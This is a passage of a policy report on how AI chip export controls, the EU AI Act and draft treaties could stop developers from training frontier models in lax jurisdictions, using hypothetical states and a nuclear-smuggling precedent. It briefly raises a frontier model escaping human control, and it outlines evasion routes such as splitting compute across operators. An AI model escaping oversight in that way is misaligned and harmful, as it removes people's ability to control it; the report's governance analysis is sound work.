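Splitting the work between operators could be harder to catch. A customer staying just below the threshold would need about 190 separate data centres to assemble the 145,000 H100s that would repeat Grok 4's run in 100 days, which is hardly practical today. With a threshold of 10,000 H100s, it would need only 15. If distributed training works at the frontier, the customer could link them without telling any of the operators, so each would know about only its own part. To catch this, some authority would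 have to compare customer records from all of them.

### Five countries and an American exclusion

The second part of the rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add another country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

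The licence requirement doesn't apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must file reports instead, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So a Malaysian company must wait for a licence to expand its data centre in Johor, while Microsoft can expand there without one as long as its supplier files the reports.

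This could make the five countries less suitable as havens, because a larger share of their compute would be under companies that the United States can regulate directly. It also gives those companies a commercial advantage. Governments in the region could reasonably suspect that this advantage was part of the purpose, and a safety agreement that copied the exclusion would probably raise the same suspicion. An exclusion for any operator that accepted inspection, whatever its nationality, would be easier to defend.

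A third part of the rule gives factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip. Without such a limit, a company in Belmar that could not buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have them made in Taiwan.

Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may penalise their countries with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also blacklist the companies and people involved. The department can use these penalties against a government that ignores evasion, as Malaysia's did for years, even if that government never agreed to anything. Members of a tiered agreement would have to decide together what counts as tolerating evasion.

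### An American lab in Malaysia

The November rule would barely restrict an American developer that trained its next frontier model in Malaysia. The developer could ship its own chips there under the exclusion, or rent chips already in place. The rule depends on who the customer is and sets no conditions on how the customer trains or tests its models. It allows a careless run by a lab in California but requires a licence for a careful run by a lab in Hangzhou that uses more than 760 H100s.

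The restriction on rented compute applies worldwide, so it seems to restore some of the limits on Chinese remote access that disappeared when the United States ended licences for listed buyers in the UAE. It does not affect OpenAI's use of the Abu Dhabi campus.

A government could still use the provisions on knowledge, linked data centres and later changes of use, but replace the test of the customer's nationality with another, such as whether a training run above a set size has gone unreported. An operator in Belmar would then need to know what its largest customers were doing, and would risk losing its chip supply if it ignored an unreported run. It isn't clear that American export law, which Congress wrote for national security and foreign policy, would allow a rule aimed at American developers abroad. The Diffusion Rule's preamble did treat help with biological and chemical weapons as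 a national security risk, which would be a starting point for arguing that it would.

### The European AI Act and where a model was trained

The EU's AI Act would follow the American lab to Malaysia if the lab wanted European customers. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, whether that provider is based in the Union or in a third country. Article 2(1)(c) extends it to providers and users of AI systems elsewhere when the system's output is used in the Union. Recital 22 gives the reason quoted earlier, preventing circumvention. (Recitals explain a European law and help courts interpret it, but do not create duties themselves.)

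Recital 106 of the EU AI Act deals with the location of training most directly. It states that providers should respect the Act's copyright duties wherever they train their models, so that none gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules. The same argument against jurisdictional arbitrage would apply equally well to safety tests.

The duties that matter most for frontier AI are in Articles 51 to 55. The Act presumes that a model could pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are lighter than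 Arden's because the provider does most of the work itself and does not need the Commission's approval before release.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has changed other dates in the Act. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments did not postpone the duties for frontier models.

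The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Withdrawal is the larger threat, since in the earlier calculation losing a large market deterred the Arden developer far more than a fine did. Under a market rule, a developer that moves must still pay for the tests, because it owes the same duties wherever it trains.

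A developer can still avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU an upcoming model that handled both images and text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about data protection law, and Meta lost little by holding back one free model. But the case suggests developers may respond to a market rule by withholding products, which is cheaper than moving a data centre. European customers then lose the product, and any danger from training the model remains.

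This gap is serious for the worst risks, because a model that its developer never offers in Europe can still escape human control or be stolen, and the effects would cross borders. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Recital 97 indicates that a model does not count as being on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether using an unreleased model to write the code for the developer's next product would fit that description. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

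| | November 2026 American rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Moving chips to certain countries, or for certain customers | Offering the model in the EU |
| An American lab trains in Malaysia and sells in Europe | Exporter's reports; no safety duties | Full duties for frontier models |
| An American lab trains in Malaysia and uses the model only internally | Exporter's reports; no safety duties | Probably none |
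| A Chinese lab rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia | The operator needs a licence | None unless it offers the model in the EU |

The two sets of rules cover different activities, but an American developer that trains a model in an exempt state and doesn't share it has almost no duties under either.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In mid-November 2026, while preparing to announce its new rule, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with India and eight other countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared task. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the materials, factories and chips that AI depends on.

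The San Francisco Declaration is a political statement and creates no legal duty to license, inspect or refuse a shipment. It could still help prevent havens if the main chip suppliers built on it by enforcing the same conditions. A buyer turned down by one supplier could not then go to another, and no single government could waive the conditions in exchange for a favour. But the declaration is about competition with China and security of supply, so making those suppliers withhold chips over an untested training run would take a separate agreement.

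Membership in Pax Silica has not protected a country from American controls either. Singapore took part in the group's first summit, and less than a year later the United States listed it among five countries with a high risk of diversion.

China has objected through its official press. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises and blockades the supply chain. It argues that shutting China out will raise costs and slow innovation, and that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. The commentary is a newspaper's opinion, but its argument matches China's position at the United Nations.

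China's objection is self-interested, since China is the country being shut out, but it raises a practical problem. A frontier safety agreement needs to bind China, and China will not readily accept that a club formed to compete with it should decide which countries get chips. The suppliers' leverage would be more acceptable if the agreement itself set the conditions and applied them to American customers too.

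### Quick to make and quick to withdraw

Acting alone, the United States can make rules faster than an assembly of a hundred states could. It announced the November rule on a Monday and had it in force by Thursday. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual period of notice and comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to the bureau.

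The decision to act took about four years. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2026 that a revised version had cleared the House and was meeting resistance from industry groups and foreign governments. The Megaspeed scandal finally made inaction more politically damaging. It would be unwise for a safety agreement to depend on a scandal to prompt action before a dangerous training run.

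The rule's early effects look large. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of that business will still go ahead later, and buyers with no Chinese customers have had to wait for chips too. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may train at home and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. If so, the rule will have moved training back to China, which is acceptable for an American export rule as long as the chips there are worse. For a safety agreement, the effect of such a move would depend on whether China was bound by it.

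US chip export rules have tended not to last. The next administration dropped the Diffusion Rule after four months. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by listed firms, and six weeks later it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025). The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then eased the review of licences for selling chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. The easier terms for the UAE followed in July. The November rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, a month before existing data centres have to comply with it.

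Frequent reversals can weaken a rule's influence on where developers train. A large data centre runs for many years, so a developer that expects a rule to disappear within months will give little weight to its penalties. It may start building in Belmar while the rule is still in force and lobby for repeal.

European law is harder to reverse, because both the European Parliament and the member governments must approve any change to the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus went through that process and delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems, so industry pressure can still affect the Act. But a developer planning a site in Belmar today has good reason to expect that its models will still be subject to European duties when the site opens.

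## Non-circumvention clauses in proposed AI agreements

A non-circumvention clause bars states or companies from evading a rule by acting through another territory or party. The American chip rules and the European AI Act have such provisions, but each is the policy of one government or bloc. Several researchers have drafted agreements in which many states would accept such provisions together. No government has adopted any of these drafts, so they provide no evidence of how companies would respond, but their wording can be checked for gaps.

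The clauses forbid four things: members helping outsiders or moving work to them, members' companies and nationals doing restricted work abroad, chip sales to states outside the rules, and exempt states hosting restricted work.

### Four proposals

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI. Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a five-hundredth of the estimated amount used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese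 inspectors at the site.

MIRI's other treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has similar rules but different institutions. In the November 2025 agreement, an executive council, initially only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. The annotated treaty gives every party a vote in a yearly conference and creates a council of 15 states. Neither text exempts any member from the main duties, so a state in Belmar's position would have the same obligations as Arden.

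*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that lack international safeguards. Under the proposed agreement, a state could likewise import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency found that it regulated frontier AI to a common standard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites this proposal as an example of a treaty with its own verification body.

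*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, much as the United Nations aviation agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines. Certified states would ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips to those states. The scheme does not cover military AI.

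*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whose duties are the closest to Arden's. Public AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure the developer paused.

### Members helping outsiders

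Article VIII of the annotated treaty forbids parties to assist, encourage or share banned research. Forbidden assistance includes funding, hosting or teaching the research and supplying chips for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly forbids its members to help anyone do what it prohibits.

Such a clause would stop Arden's government from paying for a secret laboratory in Corvia. It would do much less to stop an Arden company from leasing a data centre there, because the ban on assistance applies only to governments. Article VIII also deals with research into better AI methods and chips, while a separate article covers training runs, so a company that used familiar methods to train a very large model in Corvia might not be doing banned research.

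A clause against moving work can also be hard to enforce if it depends on why someone moved it. Article V of MIRI's agreement forbids parties to split up, conceal or reassign chips to evade registration. An operator that divided a cluster between two buildings could claim the first had run out of power, and inspectors would have to prove otherwise. Article II avoids this problem for training by presuming that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer's real purpose. A testing agreement could likewise prohibit the untested run itself, so that nobody had to prove an intention to evade.

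### Companies and nationals abroad

Article IV of MIRI's agreement requires each party to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the training limits. A government could read this as covering only entities in its territory, or as also covering its companies' conduct abroad, which the nationality principle lets it regulate. Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction is the wider term. But the annotated treaty, which uses the same wording, does not mention nationals abroad, and a developer's lawyers would surely argue for the narrower reading.

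The Chemical Weapons Convention is clearer, because its Article VII requires members to extend their criminal law to prohibited acts that their nationals commit anywhere. That provision covers only individuals, so an AI agreement would have to add companies and their subsidiaries.

A clause like this would do the most to stop the Arden developer, because it applies whether the developer builds a data centre in Belmar or rents one over a network. Arden would not need Belmar's consent to impose the duty, because it already governs the company. Its inspectors would still need Belmar's permission to enter the data centre, and without it they would have to rely on the company's records. Trager and colleagues expect controversy if a leading state insists on monitoring companies in other countries as a condition of trade.

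The clause does not cover developers founded in Belmar or Corvia. It also does little to prevent chip diversion, because the trading companies that forward the chips are usually local.

### Chips for states outside the rules

MIRI's agreement has the most detailed chip controls of the four proposals. It applies to any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Article V gives each party 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Each party must also submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Nobody may move AI chips without giving 14 days' notice and getting approval.

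The registration threshold is about a forty-seventh of the one in the November American rule. Scher and colleagues chose it to suit their very low training limits. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A testing duty that started at 10²⁶ calculations would not need such a low registration threshold, since 16 H100s would take about 200 years to perform that many.

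States that stay out of the agreement would lose access to most hardware. Under Article VI, parties would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Other advanced chips would need authorisation, and Article II defines these broadly enough to include the processors in most phones and laptops. Non-parties could still rent AI chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor their use, but the commentary adds that the parties could ban such rentals too.

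Belfield's condition depends on how a state regulates, so signing the agreement would not be enough to meet it. He warns of a "compute haven", an unregulated state that undercuts others as a tax haven does, and asks why chip-producing countries would supply one. Applied strictly, his condition would end Belmar's exemption, because a state without frontier regulation could not meet it. A tiered agreement could instead make chip sales depend on a few smaller duties, much as the Montreal Protocol tied trade in each chemical to accepting the controls on it.

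A chip clause works best against diversion and new data centres. It is weak against remote access because operators can keep renting out the chips they already have, as in Johor.

Belfield acknowledges that critics would call this as unfair as the NPT, which recognises some states as nuclear powers and denies that status to the rest. He expects states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their imports. He replies that any state can qualify by complying. That is persuasive only if a latecomer has the means to comply, which is a reason to adopt Trager and colleagues' idea of an organisation that would offer to monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the staff to do it.

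### What outsiders could object to

A chip clause obliges Arden, which has agreed to it, not to sell chips to Corvia, and it imposes no duty on Corvia itself. This answers a possible objection from Corvia that it never agreed to the clause and that, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent.

The objection is much stronger against Article XII of the annotated treaty, which would let parties, as a last resort, sabotage or attack AI facilities in other states, including non-parties. The parties can promise not to treat such attacks on one another as aggression, but their promise cannot remove Corvia's protection under the United Nations Charter. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, but it is very doubtful that this right would cover an attack on a data centre that had not yet caused any harm.

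Taiwan, the home of TSMC, presents a different problem with consent because it is not a member of the United Nations and China would probably not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan considers itself bound by that treaty's principles without being a party, and accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

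Trade law could also be an obstacle, because World Trade Organization (WTO) members may not normally ban exports to one another. The security exception in Article XXI of the WTO's agreement on goods covers nuclear materials, military supplies and emergencies in international relations, among other things. Governments have often claimed that they alone can judge when it applies, but in 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. Arden would probably have a better defence if it withheld chips because Corvia was hosting a dangerous training run than if it did so only because Corvia had not signed.

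The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose has a closer precedent in a US ban on shrimp from countries not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it expected other countries to adopt essentially the same methods as its own. After the United States became more flexible, the ban survived a second challenge in 2001. An AI certification scheme would therefore be easier to defend if states could meet the safety standard in their own way. The match is imperfect because the shrimp case relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, whereas an AI ban would need the one for protecting human life. Separate rules also cover services such as rented compute.

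An import ban would help where a chip clause fails. If Belmar were uncertified, an Arden developer that trained a model there on existing chips could not lawfully sell products based on it in certified states. The ban would depend on where the model was trained, even if the developer had tested it carefully, whereas the EU's AI Act imposes the same duties wherever a developer trains. Customs officers would need reliable records to tell where a developer trained a model. The ban would not cover models that developers use only internally.

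Governments might not enforce such a ban, since each would prefer that others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading freely with Belmar could lose its own access to certified markets. They cite a review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This supports the general idea, although states may be more willing to accept trade measures in treaties they already intend to keep.

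### Exempt states hosting restricted runs

None of the four proposals exempts any members, so none has a clause about them. The MIRI texts would require Belmar to register its clusters like every other member, and the certification scheme would require it to regulate to the common standard. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require cloud providers in every member state to run know-your-customer checks and report customers' compute use. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, but their list of provisions has no clause on states that stay out.

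If an agreement copied that treaty but exempted Belmar, an Arden developer could rent compute there without anyone reporting it. A tiered agreement therefore needs to forbid exempt states from hosting restricted runs. If Belmar enforced this ban, it would cover relocated training and remote access, whatever the customer's nationality. It would not stop a Belmar trading company from forwarding chips to Corvia.

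Belmar would have no complaint under Article 34, because it would have accepted the clause when it joined. The clause should therefore be in the original text. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the members that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under Article XIV of the annotated treaty, a single state could block an amendment.

| What the clause forbids | Relocated training | Remote access | Chip diversion | Where it appears |
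|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members helping outsiders | Stops government projects, but not private moves | Mostly open | Stops supply by governments only | Annotated treaty, Article VIII |
| Members' companies and nationals acting abroad | Closed for bound states' developers | Closed for the same developers | Mostly open | Perhaps implied in MIRI's Article IV |
| Chip sales to states outside the rules | Closed unless the chips are already there | Open on existing chips | Closed if suppliers can track resales | MIRI's Article VI; Belfield; optional in Trager and colleagues |
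| Exempt states hosting restricted runs | Closed if the host enforces it | Closed if the host enforces it | Open | None of the four |

### A model clause

A workable clause has to fit different legal systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that some countries ban certain AI practices outright while others permit them under conditions, and that an agreement written for one approach does not fit the other well. It also examines whether reporting duties specify the recipient, the trigger, the deadline and what happens if no report arrives. The following clause is meant to cover those points, and lets each exempt state choose between a ban and a licence.

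A non-circumvention clause could require a bound state to apply its testing duties to every training run above the threshold that a company based there carries out, pays for or controls, wherever the chips are. Under such a clause, an exempt state must ensure that no operator on its territory supplies compute for such a run until the inspectorate confirms that a state with full duties is responsible for it. The operator must apply 30 days before the run starts, and the inspectorate must answer within 14 days. If an operator breaches these rules, members must block chip sales to it until the inspectorate finds that it has put the breach right. Contracts that serve the same run count together, and an operator is responsible for what its records, or reasonable questions to its customer, would have revealed. An exempt state may take on full duties at any time and become responsible for runs itself.

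### A rented cluster in Belmar

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, and an Arden developer rents 60,000 H100s in Belmar for 120 days. If the chips average 40% of full speed, as in the earlier estimate for Grok 4, the run will cross the threshold after about seven weeks and total about 2.5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

Under paragraph 1, the developer owes Arden the same notice and tests as it would at home. The Belmar operator can tell from the contract that the customer will have enough compute to pass the threshold, so it has to ask what the chips are for. If the answer is training, the operator applies to the inspectorate, which checks with Arden. Once Arden confirms that it is responsible, the run can start. The developer may still choose Belmar for its cheap power or spare chips, but doing so no longer avoids the tests.

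The developer could falsely claim that it only wants to run a finished model. The operator's records would probably reveal the training, and paragraph 3 makes the operator responsible even if it never checked them. The inspectorate only has to show that the run took place without confirmation, not that anyone chose Belmar to avoid tests.

A newly created Belmar company might sign the contract instead. If the Arden developer pays for the run or controls it, paragraph 1 still applies. If the company is independent of the developer, no bound state is responsible for it, and the operator must turn it away. The same rule would stop a Belmar start-up from training a frontier model in its own country. This is the strongest version of the complaint about latecomers. Paragraph 5 gives Belmar a way out, but Belmar would then need a testing agency, which Arden has had years to build. The bound states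 could reduce the unfairness by testing the start-up's model as quickly and cheaply as they test their own companies' models.

Splitting the order would be a more effective way to avoid the threshold. If the developer rented 6,000 chips from each of ten operators, each contract would provide only about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. Under paragraph 3, the contracts count together, but as with the American threshold, the inspectorate would notice only if it could compare records from all the operators. Any rule based on individual sites will become weaker as training becomes easier to disperse.

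The operator might also ignore the clause, and Belmar might knowingly allow it. Paragraph 4 would cut off future chip supplies, but the 60,000 chips already in the building could finish the run. The main deterrent would then be the penalty that Arden could impose on the developer. In the earlier example, that penalty deterred a developer already renting in Belmar if the developer put the chance of being penalized at 3.8% or more.

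The clause suits a testing duty better than a pause. A developer that has to test its model can get the inspectorate's confirmation and carry on, but under a pause the inspectorate would have nothing to confirm.

### If chips come from more places

The first three paragraphs of the model clause would work wherever the chips came from, because they depend on governments' authority over companies and territory. Paragraph 4 depends on a few suppliers acting together, as do Belfield's proposal and most of MIRI's treatment of non-parties. If Belmar's operators could buy equally good chips elsewhere, losing their usual supplier would not matter much.

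The supply of AI chips is unusually concentrated at present. Scher and colleagues note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and that two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Belfield counts between one and three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls. He expects the concentration to last because the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

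Refusing to sell chips also gives the excluded states a reason to make their own. Belfield accepts this but replies that American export controls have already created the same incentive. In 2024 he described smuggling as relatively small and a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry as years, if not decades, away. His view of smuggling looks too optimistic given Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute. Scher and colleagues say China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

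How much a chip clause speeds up rival chipmaking depends on which states it excludes. Corvia could not fund a competitor to TSMC, but China can, and has been trying to build one. If China were bound, the clause would cover its chipmakers too, and excluded states would have almost nowhere else to buy. If China stayed outside, every operator the members cut off would be a potential customer for Chinese chips. A ban that ends when the buyer complies also creates less pressure to build a rival industry than one based on nationality, because complying is far cheaper than building chip factories.

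MIRI's agreement is even stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Sales of this equipment between parties need the consensus of the executive council, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Under Article XV of the annotated treaty, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, though this would be difficult to enforce against a state determined to leave.

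Belfield also argues that stockpiling would not help a haven for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. That is true for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but it is less reassuring if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 145,000 H100s to train in 100 days today would take about 5,400 in three years. An operator in Belmar could buy that many before the members agreed on any clause.

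## Minimal duties for exempt states

Belmar could not enforce a ban on hosting untested training runs if its officials did not know which data centres held AI chips or who was renting them. Malaysia's officials had much the same problem when the Megaspeed scandal broke. A tiered agreement could therefore include a short list of minimal duties that every member accepts, exempt or not. Belmar would have to keep track of large stocks of chips and let inspectors check its records, but it would not have to test models.

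### Six duties and what they cost

| Duty | Who does most of the work | Route it helps to close | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register large clusters | Data-centre operators | Relocated training | A small registry; operators reveal their size |
| Know-your-customer checks | Companies that rent out compute | Remote access | Staff time and less privacy for customers |
| Permits and records for chips | Customs officers and traders | Chip diversion | Slower lawful trade |
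| Inspection on request | The inspectorate and the host government | All three, by exposing false records | Risk to commercial and state secrets |
| No large training run without a licence | Operators and the licensing authority | Relocated training and remote access | Lost business; a hurdle for local developers |
| Incident reporting | Operators | None directly | Embarrassment and perhaps lost customers |

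The operator of a cluster would register it by telling a national office where the cluster is, who owns it and how many chips of each type it holds. The threshold could be 10,000 H100 equivalents, the reporting level suggested earlier. That many chips need about 8 megawatts at the density of DayOne Nusajaya, the large site in Johor, so officials could compare the register with the power company's list of large connections. If a tenant installs the servers, as Speedmatrix reportedly did in YTL's building, the tenant would have to register too.

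Heim and colleagues compare customer checks to the duties of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. The checks would cover customers who rent large amounts of computing power, not people who use a finished chatbot. A provider can probably recognise a big training run, but without access to the customer's code and data, it can't tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test. So an operator in Belmar could report the run, but Arden's inspectors would still have to test the model. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider to check it, so Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to the developer's own use of the centre.

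The United States began to set up a scheme like this in 2023. An executive order directed the Commerce Department to make American providers identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the customer checks had come into force, so they were never tested in practice.

An exempt state would start recording chips when they arrive, because an exit permit like Malaysia's does little without a list of what came in. A generous exemption for small shipments would be risky because many Chinese dealers sold only a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. Traders could instead notify customs of small shipments and wait for a permit only for large ones.

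The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another state is awkward, especially if the inspectors find nothing. The AI inspectorate should therefore be able to start an inspection itself, without waiting for a state to request one. It would also need access within a couple of weeks, because a frontier training run can finish in under four months.

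The licence for large training runs would burden Belmar the most. If Arden issued it, Arden could delay a Belmar start-up that competed with Arden's developers. A licence from a common body would be fairer, but the members would have to pay for enough technical staff for it to decide quickly. Applicants could be allowed to choose between Arden and the common body.

Incident reports would cover events such as missing chips, stolen model weights or a customer that lied about a training run. They would warn other members, but would not stop a developer from moving. Operators will hide incidents if reporting one leads to a penalty, so the agreement should punish failure to report more heavily than the incident itself.

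### From 50 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts

An exemption that suits Belmar when it signs may not suit it five years later. Under a graduation rule, a state takes on fuller duties once the compute on its territory passes a set level. Suppose Belmar's AI data centre capacity grows from 50 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts, the industry's figure for Malaysia, in five years, nearly doubling each year. The table is based on Nusajaya's density of about 1,200 H100 equivalents per megawatt and on assumed thresholds of 100,000 H100 equivalents for regular inspections and 500,000 for full duties.

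| Year | Megawatts | H100 equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4's run on all of them | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60,000 | 8 months | Minimal |
| 1 | 97 | 117,000 | 4 months | Minimal, plus regular inspections |
| 2 | 190 | 228,000 | 2 months | Minimal, plus regular inspections |
| 3 | 369 | 443,000 | 1 month | Minimal, plus regular inspections |
| 4 | 719 | 863,000 | 17 days | Full |
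| 5 | 1,400 | 1,680,000 | 9 days | Full |

Belmar crosses the threshold for full duties early in its fourth year. If it then had two years to prepare, it would reach 1.4 gigawatts before any of those duties applied. The rule would work better if it counted data centres from the start of construction. The largest take up to two years to build, so Belmar would have to start preparing when it had only about 110 megawatts running.

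Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for requiring largely exempt states to report their plans early. A state with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol" with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suspends most inspection rules. Under the original text, the state did not have to give details of a new nuclear facility until six months before nuclear material arrived there. In 2005 the agency's board changed the standard text so that a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

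A trigger based on national data-centre megawatts would treat Singapore and Malaysia alike, although a developer could train a frontier model far more easily in Malaysia. Singapore has slightly more capacity, at 1.6 gigawatts, but it is spread over about 70 sites that average 23 megawatts, while Nusajaya in Malaysia has 473 megawatts alone. The trigger would also count servers that run online shops. Counting AI chips would exclude those servers, and a separate limit for the largest site would identify the places best suited to a frontier run. The national total would still be useful as a backstop if training across several sites becomes practical.

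### Territory, ownership or use

The trigger could also count the chips that Belmar's companies own, or those its developers use, wherever the chips are. Suppose that in year 5, cloud companies from Arden own 1.2 million of the H100 equivalents in Belmar and local companies own the other 480,000. Belmar's AI developers use 20,000, and none of its companies has chips abroad.

| Basis of the trigger | Belmar's count | Full duties at 500,000? | Weakness |
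|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 1,680,000 | Yes | Belmar must supervise companies that Arden already regulates |
| Ownership | 480,000 | No | Owners can stay below the limit by registering a company elsewhere |
| Use | 20,000 | No | The count depends on customer records and can jump within weeks |

The choice would matter a great deal for China, which uses nearly three times as large a share of the world's AI compute as it owns.

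The members can use different bases for different duties. Duties to inspect data centres could depend on territory, because only the host government can let inspectors into a building. Duties to test models could depend on how much compute a state's own developers use. Belmar would then need a serious inspection service for its 1.4 gigawatts of data centres, but it would not need a testing agency until a Belmar company approached the frontier. The licence rule would cover foreign developers in the meantime.

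### A centrifuge factory that made parts "for oil and gas"

The closest precedent for minimal duties comes from nuclear smuggling. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a scientist in Pakistan's nuclear programme, sold other states the technology for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for reactors or bombs. Libya ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* from RUSI, a London defence institute. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* puts the contract at $100 million.

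Buhary Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organised much of the supply. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported Tahir's statement that in 1994 or 1995 he had sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai, for about $3 million in cash.

Tahir needed a factory to make parts for Libya. In 2001 he placed an order with SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company with about 30 permanent staff, and said the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant, helped run production. He took back the drawings when each part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. No export control covered the 300 tonnes of aluminium, which came from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore.

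SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. On 4 October 2003, authorities at the Italian port of Taranto searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and seized five containers bound for Libya. The wooden boxes inside carried SCOPE's logo. Two weeks later, according to Tahir, another shipment for Libya's programme went through Dubai and arrived without trouble.

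The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what the parts were for. The police had reason to protect the country's reputation, but Malaysian nuclear experts who examined photographs of the parts also found it hard to recognize them as centrifuge components.

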